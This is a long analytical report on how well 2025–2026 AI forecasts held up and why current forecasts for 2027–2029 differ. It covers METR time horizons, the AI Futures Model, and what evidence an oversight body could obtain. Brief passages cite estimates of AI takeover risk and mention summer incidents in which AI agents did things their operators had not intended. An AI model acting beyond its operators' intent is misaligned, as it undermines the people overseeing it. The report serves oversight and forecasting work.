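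AI had almost reached the time horizon forecast for the end of the year before the survey ended. The best published horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied doubling about every seven months, the slow trend in METR's data. Doubling every four months would have given more than six hours. As with revenue, the starting figure was out of date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already existed when the survey opened, but METR did not publish its result until 8 May.

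Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated AI's ability at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in February 2026 their median forecast was that AI would beat their score on ForecastBench, the test of forecasting skill, by 2028. By July the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The forecast could still prove right, since it was about when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them.

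These surprises changed the panel's broader views only a little. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, members forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a scale where 8 means a "technology of the century", like electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such a small change may be reasonable, because a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of how much society will have changed by 2040.

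LEAP members estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had made rapid progress, and the experts' average was 23%. Readers can easily mistake this for a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its own wording after a critic explained the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who thinks rapid progress is likely could still answer 23% if they expect most of the panel to call it moderate.

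### AI 2027 against the calendar

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The group grades the scenario by estimating how fast each quantity is moving compared with the story. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six months later. In the story, a company reaches that value in June, after about two months, so the valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

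In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, published in February 2026, the group estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

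The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. The grade for METR's time horizon varied even more, depending on which forecast it was compared with. Progress was 104% of the pace in the group's forecasting model but 66% of the pace in its original published graph, which contained an error.

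*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the working figure. But the group had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly wrong one for SWE-bench Verified, so the rise does not prove that AI sped up. The largest error was now in predicting how much the public would care about AI. In the story, China also merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but there is no sign that this has happened.

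If events move at 65% of the story's pace, something it places two years after publication would happen after 37 months. At 75%, it would happen after 32. Its authors never expected events to match the story's dates exactly, because it showed the course they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of them, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer that the story places in March 2027.

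### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a chance of about 20%. She checked them in mid-August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Task | Probability | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
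| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a simple two-hour story game | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a short film fit for a festival | 20% | Not done |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text game | 20% | Not done |
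| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal | 20% | Done in spirit |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. With more than four months left, it had already managed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Ten tasks are too few to establish that, and for several of them it is a judgement call whether AI has succeeded. For instance, AI had proved more than a dozen open mathematical results, but people told her it could not yet explain them well enough to write the paper alone.

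Her forecasts of measured quantities, published in January in Planned Obsolescence, were also too low. She expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of the year, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

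### Predictions without probabilities

Each year the *State of AI Report* makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The latest set did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

A score of 33 out of 69 is hard to judge because the predictions carry no probabilities and the authors deliberately choose unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. They also grade the predictions themselves, though they publish a reason for each verdict. They did better at predicting what companies and researchers would do (16 hits out of 26) than at predicting hardware, investment and geopolitics (5 out of 16). Many of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. For example, in 2018 they predicted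 that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade conflict between America and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

Leaders of AI companies also tend to predict advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger, whose selection favours bold claims, lists three of their predictions for 2025 as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI said agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human.

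Sceptics have made predictions too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the blogger Dan Luu checked a November 2024 talk by Zitron, a widely quoted critic of the industry. Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that firms such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent Alphabet and 17% at Microsoft, and it grew faster at all three in the first half of 2026. Zitron based his claim about Meta on an outside estimate that its user numbers were falling, which Meta's own figures did not support. His bad prediction was about business, so it is not evidence about what AI can do, and growing revenue does not prove that the companies' spending on AI will pay off.

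### Who came closest

Todd compared all these groups in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders somewhat overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, despite its reputation as an extreme scenario.

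The top and bottom of this ranking are better supported than the middle. The public expected much less than the experts on FrontierMath and on AI's share of working hours. But experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on most LEAP questions, and in spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts. The rule for company leaders is also too imprecise for planning. If it held over longer periods, something promised in three years would arrive in three to nine years.

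Todd's own forecasts for LEAP, made in August 2025, were more optimistic than most, but he predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score passed that within months and reached 94% by September. The AI Digest's participants had forecast 40% for a date a year earlier, so a group of enthusiasts was more accurate than both Todd and the more distinguished panel. Todd did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. His forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

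### Why the forecasts were wrong

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains the grounds for doubt. Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and programming, but during 2025 the improvement did not seem to spread to messier work.

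The capability index shows roughly how much this doubt mattered. The best score at the end of 2025 was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year, about twice the rate before April 2024. The new trend pointed to about 169 at the end of 2026, and the halfway forecast would have been about 166. The actual score in November was 174, eight points above the halfway forecast. Doubting the new trend would have accounted for less than half of that miss, and further acceleration for the rest.

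Many forecasters also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Todd admits to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, since both are two points. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so the natural unit of progress is the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Measured this way, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in early December 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Another nine months at the same number of percentage points per month would have given about 70%. In odds, the same rise is about five doublings, and continuing at that rate would have given about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But this rise includes o3's jump to 24% in December 2024. From a starting point just after that jump, the two methods would have given about 53% and 55%, so the choice of starting point mattered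 even more than the choice of scale. Cotra in effect used the odds scale when she converted her forecast for the capability index into a FrontierMath score, and she expected about 80% by the end of 2026.

Forecasters also relied on base rates from slower fields. Many AI Digest participants explained their revenue forecasts by assuming growth of two- to threefold a year, which would be extraordinary for most companies, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The same caution worked well where change was slow, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The people who expected public concern about AI to surge in 2025 made some of the worst forecasts in the survey.

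Some experts Alexander consulted doubt that these misses need a special explanation. As with the older forecasts, several of the misses come from the same surprise in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected AI to find having new ideas much harder than answering hard questions with known answers.

In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various outcomes in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore show, two years before the answer was known, that the group was overconfident.

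### What a good one-year forecast says about three years

In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on their 2025 forecasts as those who expected them later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work. The survey, like the 2022 tournament, suggests that a government would resolve little of the disagreement about 2029 by asking the people who forecast 2025 best.

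A forecaster's errors can also change direction. Cotra came third in the survey, and in 2025 she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for that would have made them less accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff had also been too optimistic about some benchmarks. Over 2025 the group moved its dates for advanced AI later, then in 2026 it moved some of them earlier again.

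An early-warning body also can't just lengthen or shorten a three-year forecast based on last year's error. If milestones kept arriving 30–50% faster than Cotra predicted, one she expected in 36 months would arrive in 24 to 28. If events kept running at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, one set 36 months ahead in the story would take 48. Each correction applies only to the forecasts it came from. Cotra is reluctant to apply even her own, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

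Short forecasts are more useful for finding faults in a longer projection while there is still time to fix them. The spring LEAP forecast for time horizons used an outdated starting value and a seven-month doubling time, and METR's result exposed the problem within three weeks. A three-year projection using the same two numbers would have started at half the true horizon and, if the four-month trend holds, ended too low by a factor of about 30.

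## Current forecasts for 2027 to 2029 and why they differ

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters brought forward their dates for very powerful AI, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Published dates now range from 2027 to about 2040, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six possible milestones, including AI taking over AI research, humans losing the ability to change the outcome, and human extinction.

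### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. A company would rather have a superhuman AI researcher alone than the best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all consider a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

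Paul Christiano, who heads the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the same interview, he put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" if companies go ahead at full speed. In a lecture the same month, he called the risk over three years high but gave no number, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

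Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Within three months, Patel had moved the date to 2030 at the latest and possibly 2027 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the most sceptical of the group, as his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo shows (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

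| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Assumes no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% in 2027, but not far below | Apparently |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 33% by November 2027 | Yes |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not stated |
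| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Not stated |

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil expects full automation in 2040, but they are closer than those dates suggest on the one milestone they both gave a probability for. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, against Erdil's 20%. Erdil's own wording was 10–20% over the next three years, which is a little lower and covers a longer period. Mowshowitz is closer than Erdil to the AI Futures Project. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

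### How the AI Futures Model works

Most of these forecasts are judgements. The AI Futures Project also has a causal model, which simulates AI progress many times with different settings. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which is AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

1. The model projects effective compute from the growth in chips, research staff and AI's own help. It converts the result into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which in August stood at 161 and was rising by 15 a year.
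2. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, by extending one of three trends: METR's time horizon, the revenue of the leading AI company, or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.
3. AI also improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste gets more progress out of the same chips.
4. Faster programming and better taste speed up software progress, which raises effective compute, which improves the AI again. Since August the model has also allowed for the time it takes to train a new AI with the improved methods.

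The forecasters prefer coding uplift for the second step, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. With no AI help, the uplift is 1, so they extend the excess over 1:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These values give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028, but they are rough. A present uplift of 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, would move the date to May 2029. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, would move it to November 2027. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 would add less than four months, so the forecast is less sensitive to errors in the required uplift than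 to errors in the present uplift.

### Three revisions in 2026

These were the forecasters' median dates for an automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to METR's new results. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a measurement. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

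The 80% ranges around the August dates differed widely, with Kokotajlo's ending in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the overall change as small. It presented the forecasts as somewhat more trustworthy because the three trends in the model had given Kokotajlo almost the same date.

METR's estimate for Anthropic came less than three months later. The AI Futures Project took it to mean that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast (AI's share was about 80%, and 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

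The forecasters then predicted much earlier dates. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030. By November, he thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027. The group also calculated that AI's contribution to research was now five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario, although in August it had judged events overall to be behind the scenario.

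### What went wrong in August

One miss does not refute a model, and METR's figure could be wrong. If the correct figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's effect would be only about 1.2. Still, Lifland and colleagues treat the miss as a failure of the model. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

Simulations from structural models vary settings such as the doubling time, but every run uses the same equations. The resulting range of dates therefore leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong. The range should be wider, but nobody can calculate by how much.

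The agreement between the three trends was also poor evidence. Revenue, uplift and time horizons all rise as AI gets more capable, so they are partly the same trend measured three ways. Kokotajlo also chose the settings for all three, and the group admitted that its existing views might have influenced the choices. Lifland and Halstead did allow for unknown mistakes in August, but both did so by making their dates later. Halstead, for instance, cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The surprise was instead in the direction of earlier dates. A forecaster who suspects that a model has unknown errors should usually add probability to both earlier and later dates.

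In November the group kept the old model and discarded the simulations that did not match the 1.7-fold acceleration. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, which is the least convincing of the group's new estimates. If fewer than one run in 25 reached 1.7, the remaining runs are unusual, and in a typical one AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the acceleration really came from something the model handles badly, such as extra chips for experiments, the remaining runs would match it through the wrong setting, and the error would carry into 2027. The predicted date moved later when the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026.

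It also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's help per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These four reasons to expect 2027 or 2028 are not fully separate, because they rely heavily on Anthropic's figures, including its informal staff polls. If something other than AI explains much of the company's speed-up, most of these dates are too early.

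Unlike the unmodelled forecasts, the model could give a probability for a quantity that somebody measured three months later, so the forecasters quickly found out that they had been wrong and by how much. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 for lacking intermediate predictions like this one. Each of the four disagreements below can be tested in the same way during 2027.

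### Whether acceleration compounds

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about the software-only singularity. This is the idea that better AI could keep finding further improvements to AI quickly for a long time, even with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI research to speed up greatly once companies have automated it, and expects present weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear soon afterwards. Cotra found that simply extending a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

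METR measured one increase in pace at one company, which fits both a feedback loop that is just starting and a boost that is already over. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds some evidence against the loop in Google DeepMind's progress. Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models within about six months, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI's help already determined which company leads, the company with the most help should be pulling ahead. This evidence is weak because catching up is easier than leading, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be well ahead.

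The capability index should make it possible to tell which view is right by the end of 2027. If Anthropic's models gain about 29 points over the year, the pace will have stayed the same as METR found, which would support Erdil's view. A gain of about 42 points would mean that the pace had doubled again, which would support Kokotajlo's view unless Anthropic had also greatly expanded its computing power.

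### Whether gains on well-specified tasks carry over

Patel's change of mind came largely from mathematics, where AI went in three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Critics reply that AI still cannot ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI research depends less on these abilities than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, which a computer can check. Many advances also consist of connecting existing ideas. Patel cites a researcher who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

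One objection is that somebody has to decide what to measure, and that turning a vague goal into a test that AI cannot cheat on is most of the work. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also argues that narrow inventions tend to spread, and gives the example of reasoning models, which companies first developed for school mathematics and simple programming but which proved useful much more widely.

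That is a good argument about research methods, but it does not show that AI which masters research will soon master everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI usually accept that AI may automate research. They doubt that this would soon lead to TED-AI, which may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. If they are right, AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years around 2030 and still do worse than people in most white-collar jobs, as *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes.

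The present gap is large, but its size depends on the measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks; its author had expected a factor of four. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two to three times shorter than on METR's, and that gap did not seem to be growing quickly. Naam compares 80% horizons and finds a far larger gap that is growing. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Much of the dispute is therefore about reliability. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two- to four-hour tasks but still fail too often on short ones.

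OpenAI's next figures could settle part of this disagreement. If its internal 80% horizon doubles every four months, it will reach about an hour and a half by late 2027. If the horizon is still well under an hour by then, while benchmark results have kept rising, that would support Naam's view. Video games would be a worse test, because Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online shop Steam next year.

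### How much experiments limit research

If experiments are the main constraint, faster researchers will soon be waiting for chips. Tadepalli's formula for the pace of software progress has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. With it, people can judge a claim about labour uplift by asking how many of its experiment chips a lab would give up to keep its AI models. If AI makes every researcher seven times as fast, it multiplies the pace by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of the chips for experiments would divide the pace by about the same amount. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of those chips to losing its AI models, but Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept that trade.

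OpenAI surveyed its own researchers and estimates that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the formula, that implies a labour uplift of only 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 10–12%.

The survey's estimate is a useful correction to staff polls that report twelvefold uplift, but it is probably too low for this purpose. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and was already helping researchers, so the survey leaves out whatever that model contributed. The survey also covers OpenAI, while the disputed acceleration happened at Anthropic. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

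OpenAI could ask again in 2027, this time comparing current AI with no AI. An answer of around 30% would support Tadepalli. A tenfold labour uplift, the level Cotra inferred from METR's report, would correspond to giving up about 94%. A more direct test would be a company having to move chips from experiments to paying customers for a few months. If its models kept improving at the same pace, experiments would matter less than Tadepalli thinks.

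### Whether anyone will slow development

A forecast that assumes no slowdown gives a higher chance of early arrival than one that allows for a slowdown. To use invented numbers, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that year, the overall chance is 45%. The AI Futures Project found in August that its own forecasters had not all been making the same assumption about a slowdown.

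Several of the forecasters are trying to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. If such warnings work, the predicted events won't happen by the forecast dates, and critics will count the warnings as false alarms.

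Skill at forecasting capabilities may not help much with this question. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters with the best records earned them by taking technical trends seriously, and that the same methods either can't be applied to politics or give wrong answers there. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay fits this argument, since its technical predictions held up much better than its political ones.

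Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI automation of the research is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Anthropic declares the threshold met in 2027 and its models keep improving at the same pace, that would be early evidence for those who expect no slowdown. If Anthropic or a rival stopped frontier training for several months, or a government ordered a stop, the conditional forecasts would no longer apply and nobody could score them. An early-warning body should therefore publish its probability of a slowdown as a separate forecast and define how long a pause must last to count.

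## What evidence a standing body could obtain

Most of the figures that could settle the disagreements about 2027 belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An early-warning body can count data centres and chips by itself, and it can test any model that is on sale. It needs the company's permission, or a law that requires the company to answer, to learn about a model before its release or about how much AI is helping with research.

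### Sources of evidence

The table starts with the evidence that arrives earliest.

| Evidence | What it shows | How early | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panels | Informed opinion on any question | Years ahead | The body |
| Satellite images and power data | Size of future data centres | Up to two years before they run | Anyone can collect it |
| Chip sales | Total computing power | Months before use | Chip makers |
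| Inspection inside companies | Internal models, methods, use of chips | Months before release | The company |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | How the research is changing | Months before release | The staff and the company |
| Company reports | What the company chooses to tell | Varies | The company |
| The body's own tests before release | What a new model can do | Days or weeks before release | The company grants access, the body runs the tests |
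| Public test results | What released models can do | Usually after release | Testers and developers |
| Incident reports | Behaviour that nobody tested for | After the event | Whoever had the incident |

For a three-year forecast, inspection inside companies is most useful, because only inspectors can see both the newest models and how people are building the next ones. The body's own tests come second, since the company can't choose which results to show. Construction and chip data come third, mainly because they are hard to withhold. They provide the earliest evidence, but a half-built data centre shows only roughly how much computing power a company will have in 2028, not how the company will use it. A panel adds judgement but no new facts.

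Company reports should rank lower as evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A forecaster who read that would plan differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

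The AI Security Institute points out that state testers, unlike private ones, can use secret information about national security threats. They can also track capabilities over time with their own tests. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete in the institute's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend.

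The same statement describes incidents over the summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, in which agents did things their operators had not intended. Such reports can reveal an ability that no test covered, but where reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may only mean that companies have become more open.

Staff can explain why a metric changed. Redwood Research wants a third party to ask staff at every company the same questions, and prefers respondents who understand the different meanings of "uplift" to a representative sample. Whistleblowers may disclose what a company would leave out. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told a House of Commons committee why they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).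 People who resign in protest are a skewed sample of opinion, so their evidence is best used to decide what to inspect.

### Three faults in the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data on training compute and test scores, but found that the data would not support it. Costa instead published an audit of the data in August, covering 27 closed systems and 35 with open weights.

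Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Every open system has a compute estimate but no horizon. Almost every closed system has a horizon, but 19 of the 27 have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. So forecasters can't use this record to work out how compute and time horizon are related in current frontier models. They also can't treat the missing figures as random, because whether a figure is missing depends on the developer, the release date and whether the weights are open.

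Converting results from one test to another is also uncertain. Costa compared seven systems that had horizons on both METR's original task suite and its January 2026 suite. On average, a doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would therefore become about 5.8 months on the new one (95% interval 5.0 to 6.9), even with no change in how fast AI was improving. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the two scales would take about 31 systems measured on both suites.

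The third fault is dependence on a few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit, or 73%. If METR's tasks suit one kind of model, all 52 measurements share the same error, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

That share partly reflects what Costa chose to include. Ho and colleagues found far more scores for their capability index, and Mozilla has used time horizons for some open models. The gap in compute data is harder to explain this way, because a wider search would not find figures that companies have stopped publishing.

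Costa wants every forecast to state the version of the test, the agent software and how much computing the model could use. He cites the American testing centre's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as a good example. That evaluation fixed the agent software and the token budget, included unseen tasks and reported the cost.

### Released and internal models

Public trends also lag because a company's staff may use a model for months before customers can, and some models never go on sale. A constant delay does little harm because it shifts every point by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. METR found a pace of 29 index points a year at Anthropic. At that rate, a three-month delay would put the best public model about seven points behind the best internal one.

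A growing delay is worse because the public would miss part of the acceleration. If the delay went from three months to six over a year, the public would see only nine months of progress in that year, or about 22 points. The delay may well grow when progress is fastest, since stronger models need more testing and companies have more reason to withhold them.

Mowshowitz notes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. METR placed those models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date each became available to most of Anthropic's employees. If an early-warning body could ask companies for only one new disclosure, that date and the scores for each internal model would be a good choice.

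### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of what outsiders can see and what they can disclose. Anthropic gave METR the scores of unreleased models, data on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

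METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was confidential.

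Mowshowitz reports that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a forecaster needs most. Outsiders can check some of METR's reasoning about the present pace because the index scores are public, but they mostly have to trust its judgement about whether chips, data or a shortage of ideas will slow progress next year. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything might not have settled the question, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to let a second team read it.

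Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, but that Anthropic can require some redactions. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models for an earlier study, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. All these companies gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

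### What governments can demand

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Companies may therefore not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

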